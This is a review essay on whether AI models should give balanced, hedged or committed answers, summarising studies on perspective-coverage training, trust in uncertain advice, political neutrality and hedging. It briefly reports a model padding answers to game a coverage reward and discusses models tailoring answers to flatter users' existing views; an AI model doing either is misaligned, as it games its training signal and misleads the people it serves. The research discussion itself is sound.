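- **Format**, worth up to 0.2 points, is for following the required layout.

A smaller model matches perspectives by comparing their meanings. Suppose the reference list has five views of the best man's joke, and an answer gives four, two of which make the same point in different words. If three of the five reference views have a match, coverage is 60%. Uniqueness is 75%, because three of the answer's four views are distinct. Each reference view can match only one view in the answer, so repeating a popular point doesn't raise coverage.

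The uniqueness reward was needed to stabilize the length of answers. Without it, they kept getting longer during training as the model padded them to increase coverage. But weighting uniqueness as heavily as coverage lowered the coverage score on prompts with five reference views from 54.6 to 43.7, while raising uniqueness only from 97.7% to 99.0%.

The training greatly improved coverage. The main test estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well each answer expressed the reference perspectives. Qwen3-8B scored 27.3 when prompted for several perspectives, and 47.2 after training, without such a prompt. GPT-5.4, a much larger model, scored 39.2 when prompted for several perspectives. On a separate benchmark of social and political questions, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.428, up from 0.337 with prompting alone, but GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead at 0.441. The trained model's lead over GPT-5.4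 on the main test may therefore come partly from learning the style of the training data. A language model generated most of the reference perspectives in that data and people then checked them, so high coverage doesn't prove that an answer reflects what any actual group thinks.

The judged quality of the answers also rose, which matters more for the question of capability. GPT-5.4 rated the answers for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement.

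| Model | Average rating when prompted for several perspectives | Average rating after OP-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.795 | 4.402 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.137 | 4.540 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.025 | 4.647 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.370 | 4.727 |

GPT-5.4's own answers averaged 4.583. This experiment is the closest of these to a direct test, because it measures helpfulness in the same model that was trained to represent disagreement. Its result is evidence against the idea that such training must make answers worse.

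The comparison doesn't show that a balanced answer is more helpful than a recommendation, because all the models in it were supposed to give several perspectives. Fu and colleagues also report the five qualities as a single average, so helpfulness could have stayed the same or fallen while depth and clarity improved. The ratings came from a model, not from people who needed advice, and they depend on the criteria in the judging prompt. The main tests didn't include maths, programming or following exact instructions, where a general loss of capability would be easiest to see.

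The reward also doesn't measure whether an answer helps somebody choose. Telling the best man to cut the joke doesn't raise the reward, and mentioning a view that one guest holds raises it as much as mentioning one that 70 share. A developer who wanted both coverage and a recommendation would have to add a reward for good recommendations, and would then need a way to decide which recommendations are good.

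## Whether people prefer committed answers to balanced or hedged ones

If balanced and hedged answers are less useful, we might expect people to like them less than committed ones. Fu and colleagues' ratings can't test this, because they came from a model rather than people. Psychologists have studied the question with human advisers for more than twenty years, and a few recent studies have used chatbots. These studies measure approval and trust, not whether people decide well.

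### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

Early research suggested that advisers benefit from sounding certain. Price and colleagues (2004) explained this with a "confidence heuristic", a mental shortcut in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. Suppose one usher tells the best man there's a 95% chance that the groom will laugh at a joke, and another says 65%. If the groom laughs, the best man may conclude that the first usher knew more, although both thought a laugh was more likely than not.

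People who enjoy mental effort also seem to use the heuristic. In one of Price and colleagues' experiments, they leaned more towards the extreme adviser. But *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. This effect disappeared when the situation itself was highly certain.

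An adviser who says "I'm not sure, but I think they'll laugh" sounds unsure. One who says "there's a 70% chance they'll laugh" gives uncertain advice but may sound perfectly sure of the figure. Gaertig and Simmons (2018) separated the two in 11 studies with 4,806 participants, which they reported in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*

The blog post *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022) quotes details of the studies. In six of them, people recruited online predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more if they were right. Before each prediction, they read advice, supposedly from a different person each time. The advice was always good because the researchers based it on betting markets. The researchers varied how certain the advice was and, in all but one study, how confident the adviser sounded.

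| What the adviser said | How participants rated the advice |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure but…" before the prediction | Worse than when the adviser sounded confident |
| "I am very confident that…" before the prediction | Better than without those words |
| A range of outcomes | No worse than a single certain prediction |
| "There is a 57% chance that…" | Better than a certain prediction |
| "There is about a 57% chance that…" | Better than a certain prediction |
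| "I am X% confident that…" | The same as a certain prediction |
| The team "will probably win" | Worse than a certain prediction |

Participants were no less likely to follow uncertain advice than certain advice. In a laboratory study, the higher the stated chances were, the more participants liked them relative to certain predictions.

In the last two studies, participants chose between two advisers. When one stated predictions as certain and the other gave approximate chances, most participants chose the one who gave chances, 83.8% when that adviser came first and 82.4% when that adviser came second. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* quotes the researchers' conclusion that advisers gain from expressing themselves confidently, "but not from communicating false certainty".

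Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later studied numerical estimates with a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true value. In all but one of the studies that compared an adviser's forecasts with and without an interval, people chose the adviser's forecast over their own more often when it included one, although the difference wasn't always statistically significant.

For the best man, these results favour "There's about a 70% chance that a given guest would find it fine" over "It might be all right, but it's hard to tell". Both answers express uncertainty, but only the first gives him a specific probability.

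The results may be partly due to the choice of sport. People know that a baseball game can go either way, so they may not find a flat prediction credible. Rude (2023) predicted in a conference talk that people would find a range more credible than a single figure when the matter is random, and the reverse when somebody could know the answer. Somebody could know how many guests would object, so if Rude's prediction is right, the best man might find "30 would object" more credible than "between 20 and 40 would object", even if the range is more honest.

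### Numerical uncertainty and expert disagreement

Facts and statistics are a harder test than sport because readers may expect an exact answer. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues ran four online experiments with 4,249 people for *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In the first, some participants read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others read the same figure with a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000). A third group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

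Across the four experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, while the verbal warning lowered it by 0.55. The warning also lowered trust in the people behind the number by 0.21 standard deviations, but the range had almost no effect on trust in them. Calling a figure "estimated" didn't lower trust, but it also didn't make readers see the figure as less certain.

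The wording mattered more than the amount of uncertainty. In the second experiment, the widest range was four times as wide as the narrowest, but people saw the figures as about equally uncertain. So a best man might react to "between 20 and 40 guests" much as he would to "between 10 and 50".

The researchers also tested a contested topic, migration to the UK. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less in general, but they reacted to the uncertainty as everyone else did. Finally, the researchers ran a test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% made the rate seem less certain but had no detectable effect on trust in the number, the statisticians or the journalist.

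Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* that admitting uncertainty lowered trust in a statistic among 10,519 people in 12 countries. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a verbal warning lowered it by 0.26. Admitting uncertainty didn't raise trust in this experiment or in a second one in the UK. Someone who gives a range can therefore expect to lose little trust, but not to gain any.

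These findings don't automatically apply to disagreement. A range usually reflects one source's uncertainty about its own estimate. When experts contradict one another, the reader learns that some of them must be wrong and may have no way to tell which. Gustafson and Rice, in a 2020 review of science communication research, describe the argument that people could be misled and unable to make informed decisions if they aren't told about uncertainty. That is a good reason to report disagreement among experts, but it doesn't mean that people will trust the experts, or the model, as much afterwards. Koehler's experiments on false balance are one reason to doubt that they will.

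The statement "70 guests would find it fine and 30 would take offence" has features of both cases, because it gives exact figures for a disagreement. None of these experiments tested a statement like that. It seems unlikely to reduce the best man's trust in the model much, because differences in taste among guests don't suggest that the model is incompetent. "Seven in ten cardiologists would operate" might reduce his trust more, since he would expect cardiologists to know the answer.

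### Political questions

The largest study of how people react to balanced answers from AI is about politics. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) recruited 7,434 people in the United States and collected 208,152 ratings of AI answers, released as the PARETO dataset. The study covered 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion and gun control. The researchers chose disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, over purely factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing.

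They took ten questions per issue from Reddit, with only light editing. Some were neutral, and others were as loaded as "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" Each question received eight answers of about 150 words:

- Five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick) each gave their default answer.
- GPT-5.4 wrote one answer for each side. Its instructions were to state that side's arguments as facts, without attributing them to supporters.
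- GPT-5.4 also wrote a balanced answer, with an opening, one paragraph of equal length for each side, and a closing on the trade-offs that didn't take a side.

Each participant gave their own position on four issues and read one randomly chosen answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated their agreement with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement), with 0.5 as neutral and 0.75 as agreement, so a score of 0.75 doesn't mean that 75% of people approved.

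The last column of this table is the average for an audience divided equally between the two sides.

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.685 |
| Claude's default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| GPT's default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
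| Gemini's default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.655 |
| Llama's default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.645 |
| Grok's default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.605 |

People liked answers that argued for their own side best, but they liked the balanced answer nearly as much. On average, they were close to neutral about answers that argued against their side. The balanced answer scored only slightly higher than models' default answers, beating Claude's by 0.015. Its clearer advantage was that both sides approved of it about equally, while most default answers were more popular with liberals.

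Stray and colleagues propose defining political neutrality as this kind of equal approval. They first rule out any answer if another answer gets more approval from one side and no less from the other. The neutral answer is the remaining one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides. The balanced answer met this definition on 60% of the issues, while no other kind of answer met it on more than 15%. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

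### When taking a side wins more approval

The balanced answer averages 0.685 across the two camps. This is well above the average of about 0.61 for a model that always argues the same side, but below the average of (0.74 + 0.75)/2 = 0.745 for a model that gives each reader the answer they already agree with.

The camps don't have to be equal in size. Let s be the share of readers who are on the answer's side. Using the average of the two one-sided answers, approval is:

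0.745s + 0.475(1 − s) = 0.475 + 0.27s

An answer that always takes the majority's side would exceed the balanced answer's average approval of 0.685 once about 78% of readers were on that side. With 70% on that side, it would average 0.66, slightly below the balanced answer. With 95%, it would average 0.73, and most readers would prefer it. These estimates assume that each side's approval scores stay the same as opinion becomes more lopsided. Stray and colleagues chose the most divided issues, so their data can't confirm that assumption, but the result fits the worry about false balance, which also grows with agreement.

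The same calculation applies to a model that predicts which side each reader is on and tailors its answer to match, where s is the share of correct predictions. Tailored answers get more approval than balanced ones only if s is above about 78%. An assistant that can draw on months of conversations with a reader might well be that accurate.

This kind of tailoring is flattery because the answer depends on what the reader already believes. If a supporter and an opponent of carbon taxes ask the same question, the model tells both that they are right without teaching them anything about carbon taxes. The extra approval these answers get doesn't show that the advice is better.

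A model can adjust its answers to the user without flattering them. If it advises two best men differently because one is more concerned about giving offence, it is applying their values, and the advice might still surprise them. Writing the case for one side isn't flattery either if the user asked for it.

One result suggests that readers struggle to separate fairness from agreement. People were about as likely to call an answer fair when it argued only their own side as when it was balanced. The difference averaged 2% or less and favoured the one-sided answer. Ratings for all seven statements rose and fell together, including those about trusting the AI and using it again. These results are encouraging for a developer who fears that balanced answers drive users away, but they also mean that the trust ratings partly measure whether the answer agreed with people's own opinions.

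### When people dislike balance

The average doesn't show some large drops in approval. On abortion, conservatives approved of the balanced answer 26% less than the answer on their own side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals approved of the balanced answer 14% less. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people disapproving of any inclusion of the other side, since every balanced answer gave the two sides equal space.

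Participants also explained their ratings in their own words, and few complained of false balance. One who did, about the balanced answer on school vouchers, wrote that "There are not two sides of this coin". Participants strongly disliked only 4% of the balanced answers they read, compared with 7% of the default answers and 14% of the one-sided ones. A language model sorted the comments by topic, and about 10% of the comments on the strongly disliked balanced answers were complaints about false balance. These came from roughly 15 of the about 3,700 people who read a balanced answer.

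A far more common complaint, made in 45% of the comments on disliked balanced answers, was that the answer was one-sided. Psychologists call this reaction the hostile media effect, in which people with strong opinions see even-handed coverage as biased against them. In another 20% of the comments, people described the answer as unclear or hard to follow, twice the rate for disliked default answers.

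Some participants liked a model that took a position. Of the comments on highly rated one-sided answers, 26% praised the answer for taking a reasoned stance, compared with 9% for balanced answers. One participant liked that Grok had "immediately stated" its answer on gun control.

The study didn't test answers that set out both sides and then recommended one, or answers that said how many people held each view. Participants also read other people's questions and didn't have to act on the answers. Someone can approve of a balanced paragraph about the death penalty because they have already made up their mind and want only fair treatment from the answer. The study's findings may not apply to the best man, who is still undecided and has to finish his speech.

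### Feeling represented

People can also judge an answer by whether it includes their own view. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight models and 1,208 people chosen to resemble the US population. Of the 60 questions in their benchmark, OvertonBench, 15 come from a study of political slant and 45 cover subjects such as work, religion, family and personal values.

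Poole-Dayan and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Each participant wrote a short statement of their own view on three of the questions.
2. They read all eight models' answers to each question and rated how well each answer represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
3. They voted on whether they agreed with at least ten statements by other participants.
4. The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups with similar opinions.
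5. They counted a group's view as covered if its members gave the answer an average rating of at least 4.

A model's score is the average share of groups whose views it covered. The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. If the wedding guests fell into five groups with different opinions of the joke, a score of 0.4 would mean only two groups felt mostly represented by the answer.

The score gives every group equal weight, however small. On gun control, for example, the researchers found six viewpoints. An answer that covered only two of them, the largest (held by about 61% of participants) and one held by about 5%, would score 2/6, or 0.33. If groups were weighted by size, the same answer would score 0.66. When the researchers applied this weighting, the models' average rose from 0.39 to 0.48, so larger groups were more likely to feel represented.

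Different models satisfied different groups. On carbon emissions, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini represented only the majority who favoured regulation, while Llama 4 Maverick represented only a minority who wanted to protect the economy. The score rose to 0.687 when a view counted as covered if at least one of the eight models covered it, which still left almost a third of the views uncovered.

These results show that ordinary answers, at least from 2025 models, left most opinion groups feeling poorly represented. They don't show that people want balanced answers, because nobody rated how useful the answers were or chose between them. A reader can feel fully represented by an answer that takes their side and ignores everyone else. Fu and colleagues had this problem when they used a language model to score answers to a similar set of 60 questions. The model often gave an answer with a single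 stance a higher score than one with several perspectives, so they changed the scoring prompt to ask only whether the answer contained the user's view.

Stray and colleagues also object that adding a perspective can never lower an OvertonBench-style score. But including one group's view may annoy another, and a longer answer is harder to read. A best man who gets a paragraph for each of five groups of guests might find his own opinion among them and still want a shorter answer.

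### Chatbots with opinions

In PARETO, people read a single answer. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, studied what happens when people argue with a chatbot for several minutes. They asked 83 students whether economic growth helps to protect the environment, then had each student talk for at least five rounds with one of three chatbots. One always agreed with the student, one always disagreed, and one gave an argument for the student's view and an argument against it.

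| Chatbot | Average trust, from 1 to 7 | Students who changed their stance |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5.49 | 31% |
| Always agreed | 5.17 | 33% |
| Always disagreed | 4.56 | 59% |

Students trusted the disagreeing chatbot significantly less than the agreeable or balanced one. They showed no sign of trusting the agreeable one more than the balanced one, although a study this small could easily miss a modest difference. The disagreeing chatbot also changed the most minds, so trust in a chatbot is a poor guide to how much it influences people.

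Song and colleagues' measure of trust may have favoured the balanced chatbot. They asked whether the advice seemed credible, objective and free of a hidden agenda, and a chatbot that argues both sides has an obvious advantage on the last two. When they asked about the quality of the communication, the differences were not significant after they corrected for testing several outcomes.

The disagreeing chatbot was instructed to oppose whatever the student said, so it switched sides when a student came to agree with it. Two students noticed and found it less reliable. Its low trust score may therefore partly reflect inconsistency, which was also the complaint about models that sample a new opinion each time. All three chatbots ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model, and few people have strong feelings about the topic.

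### Everyday questions

Most of the evidence on balanced answers comes from political questions. PARETO is entirely political, OvertonBench is partly political, and Song and colleagues used a question about economic policy. The few studies of chatbots on everyday tasks compare confident wording with unsure wording, so they test hedged answers rather than balanced ones.

*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a paper on how well AI agents remember the way a user likes to interact, summarises two of these studies. Xu and colleagues (2025) had people play a word game with advice from a GPT model. Players were more satisfied with plain advice than with advice that added hedges such as "perhaps" or boosters such as "definitely". Kim and colleagues (2024) gave people AI answers to search questions, some with first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but". The hedges made people less confident in the model's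 answers and less willing to act on them, but people's own answers became more accurate.

Both results fit Gaertig and Simmons's finding that people rate an adviser lower for sounding unsure. The word game also shows that exaggerated confidence can put people off. Neither result suggests that users would object to a plain statement that 30 guests would take offence.

People may also later lose slightly more trust in a chatbot that shows high confidence. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people read chatbot answers about gardening, maths and medicine, each marked as high or low confidence. They rated their trust in the chatbot before and after learning whether the answer was right. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after high-confidence answers and 0.41 after low-confidence ones. Correctness had a much larger effect. Trust rose by 0.45 points after a correct answer and fell about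 three times as much, by 1.42 points, after a wrong one.

People seem to dislike agents that hand every decision back to them. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Zhang et al., 2026) describes an experiment with an agent that posted in a group chat on the user's behalf. People trusted the agent more when it asked for approval only of sensitive messages than when it asked before every message. They trusted it about as much when it never asked as when it always did.

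None of these studies gave people a personal decision and compared a balanced answer with a recommendation. The closest evidence is the study of families with a critically ill relative, who were divided over whether they wanted the doctor to make a recommendation. Those families were weighing a real choice with a human adviser, so their answers may be a better guide to what the best man wants than thousands of ratings of paragraphs about abortion and gun control.

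## Whether people decide better when told how opinion is divided

The best man could like a balanced answer and still make a bad choice after reading it, so testing whether knowing the split helps him requires measuring what people decide. Few experiments have done this with disagreement. Many more have measured what people decide when a fact is uncertain, such as whether a road will freeze overnight. Those experiments are still relevant to the wedding, because the arithmetic is much the same for a 30% chance of ice and a 30% share of offended guests.

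### Forecasts that give the odds

In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) asked people to play the manager of a road maintenance company. For each night, participants read a forecast of the lowest temperature and decided whether to spend $1,000 on salting the roads. If they didn't salt and the roads froze, they lost $6,000. The budget was imaginary, but participants with more of it left at the end earned a larger cash reward.

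Salting is worth the cost when the chance of freezing is above 1,000/6,000, or about 16.7%. The same threshold applies to the joke if offending a guest is 5 times as bad as amusing one is good. A manager who knows only that the most likely temperature is just above freezing doesn't know the chance of freezing, much as a best man who has heard only the majority verdict doesn't know what share of guests the joke might offend.

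Participants who saw the chance of freezing as well as the temperature salted the roads more often when it was worthwhile, and less often when it wasn't, than those who saw only the temperature. They also trusted the forecast more. When the forecasts became less accurate, people who saw only the temperature grew more reluctant to act than those who also saw the chance of freezing. Advice about whether to salt didn't improve decisions on its own, but people made the best decisions when they had both the advice and the chance of freezing.

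Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) tested a more familiar decision, when to catch a bus, in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*. People earned more for better timing. One group saw no information about uncertainty. Another saw 50 dots along a timeline, each standing for an equally likely arrival time, so they could count how many times in 50 they would miss the bus if they turned up at a given moment. With the dots, the average payoff was 97% of the best possible, 5 percentage points higher than without them. The quality of each person's choices also varied less.

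The gain is modest because riders without the dots already did quite well, at about 92%. Written statements of uncertainty helped less than the dots, and their effect depended on which probability the text gave. This may be a problem for chatbots, which mostly write sentences. People may not use "About 70 in 100 guests would find it fine" as well as a picture of 70 blue dots and 30 red ones, even though both give the same figure.

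People in both tasks could act on the odds, the manager by salting the road and the rider by leaving early. Odds may be no use to somebody without such an option. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which people accepted an AI's recommendations more often when it displayed high confidence. Their decisions didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. The best man is in a better position because he can always cut the joke, and he has information about the guests that the model lacks.

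### Showing people where experts disagree

The closest tests with real disagreement come from medicine. Sleep specialists divide a night's recording into short stretches and label each one with a stage of sleep, and they often disagree about the labels. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) examined how experts' backgrounds, the quality of the recordings and the clarity of the guidelines contributed to disagreement in 4,543 cases that 36 experts had tried to resolve through a structured discussion. Some disagreements persisted after the discussion.

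The researchers then used discussions like these to create a new assistant, which they compared with a conventional one in *Ambiguity-aware AI Assistants for Medical Data Analysis* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2020). Both assistants suggested a label for each stretch of sleep and gave a numerical estimate of uncertainty. The new one also highlighted the cases likely to divide experts and presented arguments for the competing labels.

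Experts who used it reviewed a larger share of the contentious cases. Pointing out a dispute was enough to prompt a review, but the kind of argument shown affected how accurately users corrected the assistant's labels. Experts had picked some of the arguments as relevant to the case, while others were drawn at random from the scoring guidelines.

A model could help the best man in a similar way. If it read his whole speech and flagged the three jokes out of 20 that would divide the guests, he would know where to spend his time. But the researchers simulated their assistant from real expert discussions, so no model had to work out which cases were contentious. The study shows how people use good information about disagreement, and a working assistant might give them worse information. *Human-AI Interaction in the Presence of Ambiguity* (Schaekermann, 2020), a dissertation that covers this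 research, concludes more cautiously that such assistants can help people decide which labels to check and which to trust.

Reading the arguments may also teach people something. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues, 2020), ten medical generalists learned which difficult images they had labelled wrongly, and some also read the discussions in which specialists had settled those cases. Those who read the discussions understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis better. On new images, average accuracy improved significantly for one of the four conditions tested. Ten people is a very small sample, and the disputes they read about had ended in an agreed answer, which other disputes may never do.

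Flagging difficult cases can also save time. *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support* describes a program that labelled 20 sleep recordings and marked the stretches it was least sure about for a person to review. With that review, agreement with the reference labels was 0.28 higher than for the program alone, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and scoring took 60% less time than a full manual review. Having a person review any stretches would probably have produced some of that gain, so a fairer test would compare the flagged stretches with the same number chosen at random.

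Those flags marked the program's own uncertainty. *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity* (2023) tested a later system on 95 recordings. That system estimates the probability that a scorer would assign each stage, which is closer to the spread of judgment. The researchers checked its estimates against 6 to 12 human scorers per recording, but didn't test whether the estimates led to better clinical decisions.

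### A short list of possible answers

A model can also give people several possible answers instead of one. The usual method is conformal prediction, which makes the list longer when the model is less sure. In its basic form, it works as follows:

1. Developers give the model a set of new examples with known answers.
2. For each example, they calculate a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. If the model put 60% on it, the score is 0.4.
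3. To get lists that contain the right answer 90% of the time, they find the cut-off that about 90% of the scores fall below.
4. For a new case, the list contains every answer whose score is below the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.8, that means every answer to which the model gives more than 20%.

The 90% is an average over all cases, and it holds if the new cases resemble the earlier examples. Lists for particularly hard cases may be right less often.

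Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial with 450 people and three tasks. Participants identified an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, picked the emotion in a Reddit comment, or decided what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. For each task, one group had no help, another always saw the model's top three answers, and a third saw a conformal list. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, and participants knew how often. They received a bonus for accuracy.

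Each gain in this table is the difference in average accuracy divided by the typical variation between participants. A gain of 0.5 is a medium effect, and 0.8 is a large one.

| Task | Average length of conformal list | Gain over no help | Gain over a fixed list of three | How often the model's top answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 83.3% |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 67.2% |
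| Names | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 91.1% |

Conformal lists made people more accurate on all three tasks, with no consistent effect on speed. This is good evidence that people can use alternatives and benefit when the list's length reflects the model's uncertainty.

It is weaker evidence against giving a single answer, because no group saw only the model's top choice. For emotions and names, the model's top choice was right more often than people with a conformal list. On the emotion task, those people were right 59.1% of the time, but would have been right about 67% of the time if they had always accepted the model's top choice. People don't always accept a model's answer, so we can't tell how a group shown only the top choice would have done.

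### When longer lists hurt

Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with a less efficient version of the method, which raised the average list length from 2.49 to 2.77 answers. People's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. They did about as well as before with lists of any given length, but fewer lists contained just one answer, and those lists helped most.

A much larger study, *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023), collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who sorted images into 16 categories. When the list of categories they were given contained the right answer, people were more likely to choose it if the list was shorter, except on very easy images.

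These results are consistent with the theorem that free information can't hurt an ideal reader, because a longer list rules out fewer answers and so contains less information. Another of Cresswell and colleagues' findings is harder to reconcile with the theorem. People with lists tended to do worse than people with no help on objects the model was bad at recognising, such as bandages and batteries, because they trusted the lists too much.

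Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez also tested whether people should be free to reject the list. In one version, participants had to choose an answer from the list, and in the other they could also choose "Other". People were right more often when they had to choose from the list, even though this guaranteed a mistake whenever the right answer was missing. Presumably, those who could choose "Other" too often rejected a list that contained the right answer.

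Limiting people's options in that way makes sense for recognising images, where the model alone was right 84.8% of the time and people alone 76.0%. It would be a bad way to help the best man. If a model removed "cut the joke" from his options because most guests approve of it, the model would be making his decision for him.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use a conformal list isn't fully defined. The list doesn't show how likely each answer on it is, so a reader can't work out the expected value of acting on any of them.

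Suppose a model gives the best man the shortest list of reactions that covers at least 90 of his 100 guests. If 85 would find the joke fine and 15 would find it offensive, "fine" alone covers too few, so the list is "fine or offensive". He gets the same list if the split is 70/30. But if offending a guest is 5 times as bad as amusing one is good, he should keep the joke at 85/15 and cut it at 70/30. For a decision like his, the percentages are more useful than the list.

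Of these tasks, the emotion task comes closest to involving disagreement, because its "right" answers are human raters' labels. But the researchers kept only comments with a single label, so participants were never asked how readers might disagree.

### Several answers from the same model

Another way to show alternatives is to run a language model more than once and show the user all the results. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one or more AI-written passages that answered a factual question. Some of the passages contradicted one another. Inconsistent passages lowered people's opinion of the AI's abilities but improved their understanding of the information. The benefit was greatest for people who read two passages and smaller for those who read three.

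The result is about comprehension, and people can understand a topic well and still make a poor choice.

It also concerns a model that contradicts itself about facts. The best man would do better to ask a model to estimate how his guests would split than to run it three times, get "fine", "fine" and "offensive", and treat the answers as a rough poll. The coin-flip experiment by Meister and colleagues showed that a model's repeated answers can be far from the odds it would state if asked.

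### Hedges from chatbots

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an early study of chatbots, 404 participants answered medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges made participants less willing to agree with the AI and more accurate. The gain seems to have come from participants accepting fewer of its wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. Kim and colleagues reported the improvement in accuracy, although Poelitz and colleagues summarise the study as finding none.

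Poelitz and colleagues' own experiment helps explain why hedges work in some cases but not others. It used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI, GPT-4.1, picks one and places it. The person can't see the AI's pieces, so an instruction such as "place the pink spiral piece at the top left" might fit two of them. In the recordings chosen for the study, the AI had picked the right piece 36% of the time.

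The researchers showed the recordings to 210 people, who took the role of the person giving instructions. After each of the AI's messages, they could accept the placement, undo it, ask the AI to explain, or give a more specific instruction. Different groups saw different messages about the same placements.

| What participants saw | Wrong placements accepted | Correct placements accepted |
|---|---|---|
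| The AI's original message | 78% | 79% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong placements | 36% | 74% |
| The same, with hedges wherever the AI's own estimate was uncertain | 50% | 60% |
| The original message and a view of the AI's board | 30% | 65% |

People who saw only the original message couldn't tell correct from incorrect. Describing the piece helped a great deal, even without a hedge, because people could compare the description with what they had asked for. The best man could make a similar check if a model's answer identified which guests would probably object.

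In the third row, the researchers knew which placements were wrong and hedged only those. Acceptance of the hedged wrong placements fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of correct placements fell from 79% to 74%, but this change was not statistically significant.

A real assistant doesn't know which of its answers are wrong, so in the fourth row the hedges depended on how uncertain the AI's own estimate was. Of the 42 placements that received a hedge, 29 were wrong and 13 were correct. Acceptance of the wrong ones fell from 57% to 41%, which wasn't statistically significant, and acceptance of the correct ones fell from 87% to 49%. People accepted 62% of the wrong placements that had no hedge, slightly more than the 56% they accepted when the conversation contained no hedges at all. They may have taken the missing hedge as a sign that the placement was correct.

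### Why placement matters

A hedge makes people less likely to accept the answer it qualifies, which helps them when the answer is wrong and harms them when it is right.

If the AI adds 100 hedges based on its own estimate, about 69 fall on wrong placements, where they lower acceptance by 16 percentage points and so prevent 69 × 0.16 ≈ 11 mistakes. The other 31 fall on correct placements, where they lower acceptance by 38 points and so lead people to reject 31 × 0.38 ≈ 12 correct placements. If both errors are equally bad, these effects roughly cancel out. When the researchers chose where to hedge, 100 hedges prevented about 25 mistakes without leading people to reject any correct placements.

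More generally, let h be the share of hedges that fall on mistakes, and let c be how bad it is to accept a mistake compared with rejecting a correct answer. With these drops in acceptance, hedging is worthwhile if:

16 × h × c > 38 × (1 − h)

When the two errors are equally bad, h has to be above about 70%. If accepting a mistake is 5 times as bad as the other error, the threshold falls to about 32%. Hedges added at random would pass that lower threshold here, because 64% of the placements were wrong. This may be why blanket caution can make sense for dangerous medical questions but be irritating elsewhere.

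These figures are rough. The drop from 87% to 49% comes from only 13 placements, and the researchers reported it without a significance test. Participants were also judging recordings, so they never saw what happened after they asked a question or corrected the AI.

The AI hedged in the wrong places because it estimated its own uncertainty poorly. On the study's recordings, its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right placements from wrong ones. The newer GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also had trouble with this game. When the researchers added similar-looking pieces, all three models made many more mistakes but reported only slightly more uncertainty. They often chose a look-alike with almost as much confidence as they would have had in the right piece.

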